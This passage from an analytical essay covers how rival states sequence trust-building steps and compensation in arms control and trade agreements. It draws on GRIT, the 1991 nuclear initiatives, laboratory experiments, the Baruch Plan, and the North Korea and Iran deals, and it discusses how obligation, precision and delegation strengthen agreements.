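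The growth condition explains most of the apparent conflict between Kydd's advice to make the first gesture a real sacrifice and Watson's advice to start small. A first step is informative if a cheater would lose more by taking it than it could hope to gain from the resulting trust, so the step's size matters relative to what comes next. A small gesture can be convincing if the next step is only slightly larger, but a cheater will gladly make one to win a major concession.

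Real adversaries also bargain while they build trust. In a chapter written with Robert Trager in *Essays on The Theory of Bargaining and Economics of Matching Platforms*, Park (2022) finds that bargaining prevents states from fully revealing their intentions. This is presumably because a state that shows how much it wants cooperation can expect tougher demands. Still, adversaries who begin with little trust are better off when they combine bargaining with trust-building, and they do better by going slowly. Because this takes time, Park concludes that states should seize an opportunity to begin when one appears.

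### Osgood's unilateral steps

Two governments that distrust each other may be unable to agree even on a first step. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one of them take the first step without an agreement. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a conciliatory step as part of a deliberate policy, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites the rival to reply in whatever way it chooses. The step should be easy to observe and must not weaken the government's ability to retaliate. If the rival replies in kind, the government can take a bolder step next. If it doesn't, the government continues for a while with other small steps. If the rival tries to take advantage, the government responds firmly but without escalating.

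Unlike Watson's schedules, GRIT tolerates some unanswered steps. Osgood thought that a hostile government would dismiss the first few as propaganda, so stopping after one failure would end the process before it had begun. A rival can therefore receive several concessions without making any in return. Announcing increasingly large steps may also give a cheater a reason to reply politely and wait for the larger ones, although Osgood limited this risk by tying the size of each step to earlier replies.

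"The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, treats the events of 1963 as a partial test. In a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said that his country would stop making strategic bombers. The two governments signed a hotline agreement on 20 June, and the test ban followed in August. In October, Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union, and both countries supported a United Nations resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The exchange had slowed by late October, before Kennedy's assassination.

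The sequence resembles GRIT, but neither side gave up much in most of the early steps. Neither country had tested a weapon in the atmosphere since the previous year, and the United States had just completed a large series of tests. The West could not easily check Khrushchev's promise about bombers, and he may have planned to replace them with missiles anyway. By Kydd's standard, such gestures should have changed few minds. They may still have helped by making it easier for each leader to defend negotiation at home.

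The thaw has other possible explanations. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him a reason to improve relations with Washington. The timing also weakens the case for GRIT, because Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three nuclear powers had already agreed to hold test ban talks in Moscow. A later Soviet initiative failed more clearly. Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, invited the United States to do the same, and extended the halt repeatedly. The Reagan administration called it propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

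Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, proposes that Washington and Beijing each begin with unilateral steps that require little sacrifice, such as restating American support for a peaceful resolution over Taiwan or showing more willingness to use military hotlines. Harder steps could follow, including greater openness about new weapons. Freeman notes that most of the easier steps require little more than statements by leaders. However, a government with hostile plans could make the same statements. Hotlines and rules for encounters at sea might still be worth having, since they reduce the risk of an accidental clash even if neither side learns anything about the other's intentions.

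### The nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were by far the largest reciprocal cuts made without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home all its overseas nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles and destroy them, along with those already at home. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar promises and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, added further cuts in January 1992.

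The withdrawals were quick. By May 1992, all the short-range weapons in the other former Soviet republics had gone to Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals from abroad and from ships were complete. The United States finished dismantling the ground-launched warheads in 2003.

Much less is known about what Russia destroyed. The initiatives provided for no inspections or data exchanges, and Russia has never published figures that outsiders could check. Independent estimates put the Soviet stockpile of short-range warheads at 15,000 or more in 1991, and Russia's at between 1,000 and 2,000 in recent years. This fall suggests that Russia carried out most of the cuts, although it would have had to retire or replace old warheads anyway. American officials have repeatedly questioned whether Russia eliminated all the warheads for ground-based weapons, as it had promised.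 Without a treaty or agreed definitions, they had no procedure for settling the question.

Both governments had reasons besides reciprocity to make these cuts. The Soviet Union's military alliance, the Warsaw Pact, had dissolved in July 1991, so the United States had lost most of its reasons for keeping nuclear artillery in Germany. The failed coup in Moscow that August made both governments anxious about who controlled the Soviet warheads. Gorbachev also faced an economic collapse. Because each side was largely giving up weapons it no longer wanted, neither had much temptation to cheat, and the cuts were weak evidence that either could be trusted.

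The two sides also started with an enormous step rather than a small one, and it came after four years in which they had signed treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms. Any testing of intentions had happened earlier. The initiatives show that two governments that have lost interest in a class of weapons can cut it much faster by announcement than by treaty, but they offer little guidance on weapons that either side still wants.

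### Testing the idea on students

There are too few historical cases to separate the effect of gradual steps from other influences, but laboratory experiments can vary the steps alone. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin play 1,100 pairs of linked prisoner's dilemmas. In each game, a player either pulled x points towards themselves or pushed 3x points to the other player. The values of x in the two games always added up to 10, but the computer varied how much of it fell in the second game. Players never met the same partner in more than one pair of games. Two partners earned 20 points between them if both always pulled and 60 if both always pushed.

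| Share of the stakes in the second game | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation in the second game | Average joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Joint earnings peaked when the second game was somewhat larger than the first, and Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that the best ratio is between 1.5 and 2. The benefit over two equal games was small, at 1.5 points out of a possible range of 40. When the second game was worth nine times as much as the first, players cooperated in 78 per cent of their choices in the first game and only 8 per cent in the second. Across all the pairings in which both games had something at stake, 232 pairs began with mutual cooperation, but only 26 of them repeated it. In 127 of them, both players cheated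 in the second game.

This is how patient cheaters would behave on a steep ladder, but the players also knew that the second game was the last, so they had no selfish reason to cooperate in it. Hua and Watson cite a 2019 follow-up study in which players could choose the stakes themselves and achieved cooperation by starting with small ones.

Kartal and colleagues asked whether people do better when they can start small. They recruited 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz to play as senders or receivers in relationships of unknown length, with a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round. A sender chose how far to trust the receiver, who could return the trust or default and keep more. In half the sessions, senders could offer low, medium or high trust, while in the other half they could offer only high trust or none. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust.

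In the theory behind the experiment, small steps help when trust is so low that people would otherwise refuse to deal. If they would have taken the risk anyway, testing wastes time at low stakes. The results broadly followed this pattern. Kartal and colleagues measured joint earnings on a scale where 0 is what the players would earn with no trust and 1 is what they would earn with full cooperation in every round. In the safest version, a sender without small steps needed to be only 16 per cent confident that the receiver was trustworthy to take the risk. Pairs scored 0.33 with small steps available and 0.46 without. In the riskiest version, the sender needed to be 33 per cent confident, and computers programmed always to default replaced three more receivers. Pairs there scored 0.13 with small steps and 0.01 without. Joint earnings did not differ significantly in two intermediate versions.

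Even in the riskiest version, senders who could take small steps did no better on average than if they had trusted nobody. They avoided the losses of senders who could choose only high trust or none, but the gains went to the receivers. Most senders sensibly opened with low trust (54 to 69 per cent, depending on the version). In the safest version, human receivers reciprocated low trust in the first round 59 per cent of the time and high trust only 24 per cent.

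Gradual steps can also help people who have no wish to cheat. In a weakest-link game, a group succeeds only if every member contributes, so one nervous member can spoil it. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran such a game at Renmin University of China with 256 participants (Nikolov 2015, the study's public registration). Some groups faced a high required contribution from the beginning, some started low and jumped to the high level after a few periods, and some climbed to it gradually. Ye and colleagues found that the groups that climbed gradually coordinated best once the stakes were high, so a low start alone was less effective than a gradual climb. They attribute this to learning, since each success makes members more confident that the others will contribute next time.

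The sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to states. In *Cooperative Behavior When the Stakes Are Large*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) observe that even generous laboratory studies rarely involve more than a few hundred dollars, which leaves open how people behave when much more is at stake. Andreoni and Samuelson's students cooperated more readily when less was at stake, so a rival's cooperation in a minor first step may be a poor guide to how it will act later. Governments also talk to each other and know each other's history, whereas the students in Wisconsin played with strangers through a computer.

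The direction of the effects is more likely to hold, because it follows from incentives that governments share. Kartal and colleagues found that small steps raised joint earnings only in the version of the experiment where extra partners were certain to default and senders had relatively little to gain from trust. Armed rivals, too, often have reason to expect betrayal. But a state may discover a breach years late and still faces the same rival afterward, whereas senders in the experiment saw every default immediately and drew a new partner for the next relationship. A state's first step therefore has to be small enough that the state can survive a betrayal, even if such a step reveals little about the other side.

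## Ordering the steps when one side has more to gain from cheating

Rivals are rarely equally tempted to cheat. With the payoffs used so far, which are the same for both sides, each side needs a discount factor of at least 0.32 to comply. If one side would get 6 instead of 3.2 from cheating while the other complies, perhaps because it can hide a weapons programme more easily, its threshold rises to (6 − 2.5)/(6 − 1), or 0.70. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.65, only the less tempted one will comply.

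In this example, keeping the agreement forever is worth 2.5/0.35, or 7.14, to either party. Cheating is worth 7.86 to the tempted party, so complying falls short by a small amount, 0.71. Its rival would get only 5.06 from cheating, and could give up as much as 2.09 without gaining a reason to cheat. The difficulty is transferring some of that surplus in a way that changes the tempted party's behaviour.

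### Asking for less, or paying later

One option is to ask less of the side with more to gain from cheating. If its payoff changes in proportion to its restraint, it will accept up to 93 per cent of the full limit while the other side accepts all of it. Trade agreements often give one side more time instead. *The Economics of Special and Differential Trade Regimes* (Conconi and Perroni, 2004) gives the example of the world trade rules on intellectual property, which industrialised countries had to apply within one year, developing countries within five and the least developed within eleven. In the paper's model, a large country opens its market early and a small one follows later, under threat of punishment. The delay helps because capital in the small country's protected industries wears out in the meantime; without some such change, a smaller first step only postpones the cheating.

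Compensation can close the gap permanently, but only if it arrives late enough. A payment of 0.8 on the first day is larger than the shortfall of 0.71 but does not close it, because the tempted party keeps the money whether it complies or cheats. A payment of 0.4 in every later period works better, because it is worth 0.74 at the start and a party that cheats forfeits all of it. Placing a party's benefits late in an agreement to give it a reason to stay is called backloading.

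*Paths of Efficient Self Enforcing Trade Agreements* (Bond 2007) works out this logic for trade deals, where the transfer is usually a concession on another issue, and finds that transfers reduce the patience an agreement requires when the parties differ. In the example here, they lower the required discount factor from 0.70 to about 0.62. They can't lower it further because the side making the transfers can break its promise too. At a discount factor of 0.60, the tempted party would need a transfer of 0.83 per period, but its rival would cheat rather than transfer more than 0.62.

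### An efficient agreement that starts small

Earlier explanations of gradualism relied on something changing between steps, such as what the parties had invested or what they knew about each other. Bond and Park (2002), in *Gradualism in Trade Agreements with Asymmetric Countries*, found that gradualism can occur without such changes, between two countries of unequal size whose economies stay the same throughout. When one country is close to cheating and the other has more than enough gains to keep complying, the efficient agreement begins with some tariffs still in place and ends in free trade. Onder explains that the agreement promises the tempted country a rising payoff, so it has more to lose by cheating as time passes and will keep to lower tariffs.

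Suppose, for example, that the tempted party only breaks even for three periods and then gains 25 in every period after that, with a discount factor of 0.8. If it cheats, it avoids that period's sacrifice but forfeits all its later gains. Those gains are worth 64 to it in the first period, 80 in the second and 100 from the third onwards, and their value rises only because they are closer. It will therefore keep a limit that requires it to give up 64 in the first period, 80 in the second and 100 from the third onwards.

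Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, proved that this pattern holds generally when only one side can break the current bargain. For example, an employee who could shirk works longer and longer hours for pay that barely covers the effort, and collects the surplus later. This early period lasts longer when the employer has more bargaining power. If the employee has all the bargaining power, the final terms apply from the start. A slow timetable may therefore reflect the stronger side's wish to keep more of the gains, even when its negotiators defend the timetable as a test of trust.

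Ray assumes that the employer honours whatever it has agreed for the current period, and he notes that the employer's profit falls to zero just when the employee's reward begins. The employer might therefore not pay. That risk is much greater between rival states, because a government can cancel a payment as easily as a rival can resume building weapons.

The argument about timing, that a reward influences only the behaviour that comes before it, applies to weapons as well as tariffs. The side less tempted to cheat can also take larger steps at the start, provided it can survive being cheated. However, a country that loses a year of exports can raise its own tariffs the next year, but it cannot take back the location of its missile factories once a rival knows it. Money can compensate for lost trade more easily than for lost security, and the recipient may spend it on the weapons programme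 it was meant to stop.

Retaliation is also harder to arrange. World trade rules allow a country to withdraw only concessions equivalent to those a cheater withheld. Lockwood and Zissimos (2002), in *Trade Agreements with Limited Punishments*, show that under this rule countries never reach free trade, however patient they are. Arms treaties seldom limit retaliation this way, but a state that has scrapped its missiles is physically limited in how it can retaliate until it builds more. Lockwood and Zissimos also cite a finding that a country much larger than its partner may prefer a trade war to free trade. A state that expects to win an arms race may likewise prefer the race to an agreement, and if it does, no ordering of the steps will help.

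### Paying in knowledge

A leader in a technology race can also compensate its rival by sharing knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain for AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes.

In the model, two states can do research in each period. Research may produce a discovery, and may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery could be the breakthrough that decides the race. Under the bargain, only the leader does research, and each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. The laggard gets tested knowledge without paying for research, the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough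 first, and there are fewer accidents.

The bargain can depend on the exact size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. If the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. They expect this pattern when discoveries come quickly, their everyday benefits are moderately large, each is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and the stakes of winning are high. Higher stakes help because they make the leader willing to share with a more distant rival to prevent a race. When they cut the loser's penalty per period from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader would not share at any gap. If everyday benefits are small, a large enough lead prevents a race by itself because the laggard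 gives up.

Paying a laggard to stop research can fail where sharing knowledge with it would work. A laggard that accepts money and stops research falls further behind, until the leader could stop paying without fear of a renewed race. The laggard foresees this and resumes research before that point, which gives the leader a reason to stop paying even earlier, and the deal unravels. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat. Backloading likewise requires that the party waiting for a reward can still hurt the other side when the reward falls due. Stafford and Trager also found cases where only cash works, and cases where sharing survives even though the leader cannot detect secret research, for instance because the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful.

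In the model's bargain, the laggard agrees to lose the race and bears a cost in every later period, while the leader is free to continue. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, by contrast, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader runs a certain distance ahead of what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Neither model settles how the gap between American and Chinese AI would affect a deal.

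Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, and the superpowers added promises of help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The offer of help seems to have persuaded some states to join, but alliances also protected many of them. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek the bomb, which is a serious problem for any agreement that offers a related technology in exchange for restraint. Knowledge about safety may be easier to share. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during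 the Cold War.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, a US delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining to enrichment. States would first set up the authority and agree on punishments that no great power could veto. The authority would probably have started by surveying the world's uranium. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining secrets only after the controls were working.

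Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would sign a ban and destroy all their bombs within three months after it took effect. They would work out detailed controls separately, and the great powers would keep their vetoes.

Both governments had reason to object to moving first. The bomb was Washington's main means of offsetting the larger Soviet army, and outsiders had little chance of checking a ban inside a closed country. Truman told Baruch not to throw away the American gun until he was sure that others could not arm. The survey would have shown foreigners where Soviet uranium and some of the Soviet military industry lay while the United States could still bomb them. The Soviet bomb programme would have come under outside control during a transition that Washington could delay. The authority would also have answered to a United Nations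 in which the United States had far more friends than the Soviet Union did.

The Soviet step would have been harder to reverse than the American ones. The Soviet Union could never have taken back what the survey revealed, whereas the United States could have halted the transition at any stage before the last. Even after scrapping its bombs, the United States would have known how to build more. That knowledge also slightly weakens the American case against Gromyko's order, although rebuilding would have taken time.

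The sequence never reached its first step. At the end of December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not proceed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. *International control of powerful technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from the period that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence. But support for the goal did not lead to agreement on the order of the steps. Better-matched steps might have helped, such as an early halt to American bomb production in return for the survey. Still, Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he may have been unwilling to give it up on any terms.

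### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

By mid-1994, North Korea had removed about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. They contained enough plutonium for around five bombs. In October, it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. The agreement placed each side's most valuable steps near the end.

| Stage | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
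| From the start | Freezes the reactor, the plutonium plant and work on two larger reactors, under IAEA monitoring | Supply fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year, and begin to ease trade barriers |
| When much of the new reactor project is complete | Lets inspectors establish how much plutonium it made in the past | Deliver the key nuclear parts afterwards |
| As the new reactors near completion | Gives up the spent fuel and dismantles the old plants | Finish two power reactors, with a target date of 2003 |

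North Korea complained that it had stopped its own reactors at once in return for new reactors that were years away. American critics replied that the United States was sending oil to a government that still had the fuel rods and could put off questions about its past nuclear activities. Republicans who opposed the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing. Oil deliveries often ran late, the United States did not substantially ease sanctions until 2000, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002.

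North Korea could restart its reactor within months, and the Americans and their partners could stop building the reactors they were supplying. But neither side could undo everything. The Americans and their partners could not take back the oil North Korea had burned, and North Korea's two larger reactors decayed so badly during the freeze that it never finished them.

The sequence broke down between the freeze and the inspections of past activity. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. They said its diplomats had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

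Repeated delays to the reactors made them worth less to North Korea, so it had less to lose by cheating. The delays probably do not fully explain the cheating, because North Korea seems to have sought enrichment technology by the late 1990s, while it was still receiving oil. The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, but North Korea kept the spent fuel throughout, so it could resume its weapons programme quickly when the exchange ended.

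### The two nuclear deals with Iran

In November 2013, Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The two sides took small steps at roughly the same time. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, diluted or converted its stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and installed no more centrifuges. In return, Western governments suspended some lesser sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil money in instalments, some of which depended on Iran's progress in diluting the uranium. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in force.

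Either side could have reversed most of this within months, but both largely kept to it from January 2014 until the full deal replaced it. The small instalments limited what either could lose. Iran also had a much larger reward ahead, so its compliance was weaker evidence of how it would act after receiving it.

The order of steps was a central dispute in the talks on the full deal. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, demanded that sanctions end on the day of signing, while the Americans wanted inspectors to confirm Iran's cuts first. Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran made the physical changes first, and most of the relief came on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA confirmed them. By then Iran had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, sent abroad about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The most lasting legal steps were left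 until 2023, when the American government was to ask Congress to repeal sanctions and Iran was to seek ratification of its wider inspection agreement.

Iran could not reuse the Arak core, but it could take its centrifuges out of storage and enrich more uranium. An American president could restore sanctions with a signature. Iranian critics therefore complained, with some merit, that their country had given up equipment and material for a promise. American and Israeli critics complained, also with some merit, that Iran had received its money early and could wait out the main limits on enrichment, which would begin to expire after about ten years.

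The sequence broke down in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began to restore sanctions, although IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its main limits. Iran kept to those limits for another year, then exceeded them in announced stages, usually 60 days apart, to press the remaining parties for economic relief. By June 2025, it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions in September.

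The negotiators had treated Iran as the party most likely to cheat, and continuing sanctions relief gave it a reason to comply. But the United States had received Iran's largest concessions by January 2016, and the deal offered little further reward to a president who expected to get better terms through pressure.

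## What legal form adds to a promise

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment rather than a treaty. The Obama administration chose that form because two-thirds of the Senate would almost certainly not have approved a treaty, and President Trump left the deal in 2018 by announcing the withdrawal. In other ways the deal resembled law more than most arms treaties do. It ran to about 160 pages, set exact ceilings on centrifuges and uranium, and relied on IAEA inspectors to report whether Iran stayed below them. Fifteen months after leaving the Iran deal, Trump also took the United States out of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate had approved. Its binding status did not keep him in, but he had to give six months' notice, and his government defended the exit by accusing Russia of a breach.

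### Eight combinations

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) defines the three dimensions of legalization. Obligation means that the general rules and procedures of international law apply to a state's conduct under the agreement. Precision means that the rules define unambiguously what they require, allow or forbid. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently. Rating each as high or low gives eight combinations.

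| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | European Community law; the world trade agreement on intellectual property |
| II | High | Low | High | The European Economic Community's original competition rules |
| III | High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties; the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| IV | Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, the 1992 UN plan on environment and development |
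| V | High | Low | Low | The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| VI | Low | Low | Moderate | The World Bank; the UN's specialised agencies |
| VII | Low | High | Low | The Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Spheres of influence; the balance of power |

The top three rows are hard law and most of the others are soft law, although the last involves hardly any law. Washington and Moscow wrote detailed, binding limits on their missiles but let no outsider judge whether they had kept them, which puts their treaties in row III. The Limited Test Ban Treaty belongs there too. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 accord between the Eastern and Western blocs on borders, security and human rights, was fairly precise, but the parties specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. The Iran deal probably belongs in row IV.

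Abbott and colleagues gave obligation the most weight and precision the least when ordering the rows, and they warn against reading the table as a strict ranking. Their delegation scale also suits trade better than weapons. Courts and binding regulations are at the top, and monitoring with published results is fifth of eight levels, but rivals who fear secret cheating may need monitoring more than a court.

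The definition deliberately excludes how much an agreement requires and whether states comply with it. A treaty can therefore be very hard law and require almost nothing. Excluding compliance also makes it possible to ask, without circularity, whether legalization improves it.

### Obligation and the cost of a breach

A state that breaks a treaty becomes legally responsible for the breach whether or not it intended one, and owes reparation to any state it has injured. The injured state may take proportionate countermeasures. A state that ignores a non-binding accord faces only political complaints. Abbott and colleagues add that governments bound by a legal commitment can no longer defend their conduct by appealing only to their interests, and have to argue about the text, its exceptions and the facts.

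No court is likely to make a nuclear power pay reparations. The political scientist Charles Lipson started from this point in his 1991 article *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, which Simmons and Steinberg (2007) reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*. He argued that comparing treaties to domestic contracts is seriously misleading, because states have to enforce their own bargains. A government uses a treaty's solemn form to stake its reputation on a promise. Breaking the promise would then do it more political damage, and it accepts that risk to get a similar promise in return.

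The payoffs used so far can show how much such a cost might matter. Let L be the reputational and domestic cost of a breach, which the cheater pays once, in the period when it cheats. The condition for keeping the agreement becomes

δ ≥ (T − L − C)/(T − L − R).

With T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, a legal cost of 0.3 lowers the required discount factor from 0.32 to 0.21. In the earlier example, the more tempted party, with T = 6 and a discount factor of 0.65, fell short of complying by 0.71. A legal cost slightly above 0.71 would make that party comply without any payment from its rival.

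The same L would do little to deter a breakout that ends the game. If the cheater receives 3.2 in every later period, then at a discount factor of 0.65 cheating is worth 2.0 more than compliance, so L would have to be nearly three times as large. L may well be smaller in that case, because a state that expects to dominate its rivals has less use for their trust. Legal obligation is therefore most useful when a government is nearly indifferent between complying and cheating.

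The size of L also depends on who is promising. Lipson notes that a state with a poor reputation risks little by staking it again, and that a breach does less damage if nobody sees it or if circumstances seem to excuse it. Hitler and Stalin each found their 1939 pact useful because it divided Eastern Europe between them at once, so neither had to rely on the other's promises for long.

Some of the resistance to backing out of a treaty is domestic. In 1985, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defences that would have allowed more testing of space-based weapons. Senators who had the original ratification record objected, and Congress funded only tests that the traditional reading allowed. The treaty gave domestic opponents an argument they would not have had against a change in an informal policy.

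A binding commitment limits a government's freedom to change course, so most arms control treaties allow withdrawal. The usual clause, first used in the Limited Test Ban Treaty, lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Although each party judges this for itself, Abbott and colleagues observe that the drafters meant the clause as a constraint, since others might have assumed an unconditional right to leave. The notice period may be the more useful part of the clause, because it gives the remaining parties time to respond, unless the departing state cheats before it gives notice.

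### Precision and the recognition of a violation

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty legally binds the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, but nobody can say exactly when a government has broken that obligation. SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons signed in 1979, was much more exact. It allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and counted a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from an existing one by more than 5 per cent.

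In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type, the SS-25. Soviet officials said it was a modernised version of the old SS-13. The precise rule reduced a general suspicion about Soviet intentions to a question about a few measurements, though it did not settle the dispute. The rule also made a limited response easier to justify. In June 1985, according to Lipson, President Reagan called the missile a violation that the Soviets could not correct and reserved the right to respond in proportion.

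Vague wording weakens deterrence even when each side can see everything the other does. Suppose that after each period of cheating, the victim concludes that a breach has occurred, and starts racing, with probability q. The cheater collects T until that happens. The agreement then holds if

δ ≥ (T − C)/[(T − C) + q(C − R)].

When q is 1, the threshold is 0.32, as before. If loose wording lowers q to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.48, and at 0.25 it is 0.65. The calculation leaves out a second danger, that a government will mistake a rival's permitted conduct for cheating and retaliate.

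Precision matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. A domestic legislature can forbid reckless driving and leave judges to decide what counts as reckless. Abbott and colleagues point out that few international agreements have such judges, so the states that a vague rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves.

A precise rule takes longer to negotiate. The SALT II talks, for example, lasted six and a half years. A precise rule can also permit behavior that a vaguer one would discourage. A driver who normally drives at 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign that says "drive slowly" than for one that sets a limit of 55. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. A broader rule against increasing striking power might have covered this, but the two governments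 would probably have disagreed about what it meant.

### Delegation and the neutral finding

When two rivals accuse each other of cheating, other countries may be unable to tell which is right. Retaliation by the victim can then look like a new breach. A finding by an outside body helps the victim respond without damaging its reputation, and may persuade other countries to join in. If their sanctions cut a cheater's payoff in every later period from 1.0 to 0.6, the required discount factor falls from 0.32 to 0.27. This modest improvement depends on other countries being willing to act.

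The superpowers did without such a body. They took complaints under the SALT agreements to a Standing Consultative Commission, where their own representatives talked in private and nobody could issue a ruling. The reciprocal nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992 lacked even a commission like this. Even when an outside body does report, a government can ignore its findings, as Trump did with the IAEA's reports on Iran.

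Delegation usually involves the largest sacrifice of sovereignty, because the outside body has interests of its own and a government can't be sure how it will rule. States can limit this risk by writing the rules in more detail. At the 1998 conference that set up the International Criminal Court, for instance, the United States pressed for clear and specific definitions of every offence to leave the court less discretion. *The Concept of International Delegation* observes that precision may therefore be a sign of low delegation, even though both count towards legalization. US–Soviet arms treaties fit this pattern, with detailed rules and little delegation.

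Strong outside enforcement may also weaken states' own efforts to keep an agreement. Scott and Stephan raise this possibility in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, citing studies of contracts between individuals in which the threat of coercion seemed to crowd out people's own efforts to keep a bargain. Rival powers have rarely accepted enough coercion to test whether the same happens between states.

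### Why states choose soft law

States often decline to use formal treaties, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring, even though these tools could make their promises more credible. Guzman (2003) treats all three as ways to increase what a state loses by violating an agreement. A likely reason for declining them is that the violator's loss does not compensate the victim. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other party, but when a government damages its reputation by breaking an agreement, the victim is no better off. Two governments that think they may sometimes have to break a rule could therefore both prefer a weaker penalty.

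The political scientist Beth Simmons summarises an argument by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal that states use hard legal language to make their later dealings less burdensome, and soft language when the negotiation itself would be too burdensome. Hard law requires the parties to settle the difficult questions before they sign, while soft law lets them leave some for later. Leaving them can be sensible when a technology is changing too quickly for anyone to know the right limit. Soft law also infringes less on sovereignty, so governments with different worries can accept it more easily.

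Lipson gives four reasons for keeping an agreement informal. Governments may want to avoid a visible pledge, avoid ratification, keep the terms easy to change, or reach a deal quickly. Several of these reasons applied in the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy had days to reach a settlement and secretly assured Khrushchev that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have taken months and made the concession public.

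Informal restraint can also last. When the first SALT agreement on offensive weapons expired in October 1977, both sides announced that they would keep observing it while they negotiated SALT II. The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments largely kept to its limits until after the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, even during Reagan's arms build-up. Each made its restraint depend on the other's. The unratified text still defined the limits, so this record is better evidence for the value of precision than of legal obligation.

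Informality may especially suit powerful states. Koremenos (2014) cites Cogan's argument that informal understandings give strong states authority when their privileges could not be openly acknowledged in a formal text. Weaker states may see this as a reason to insist on a treaty.

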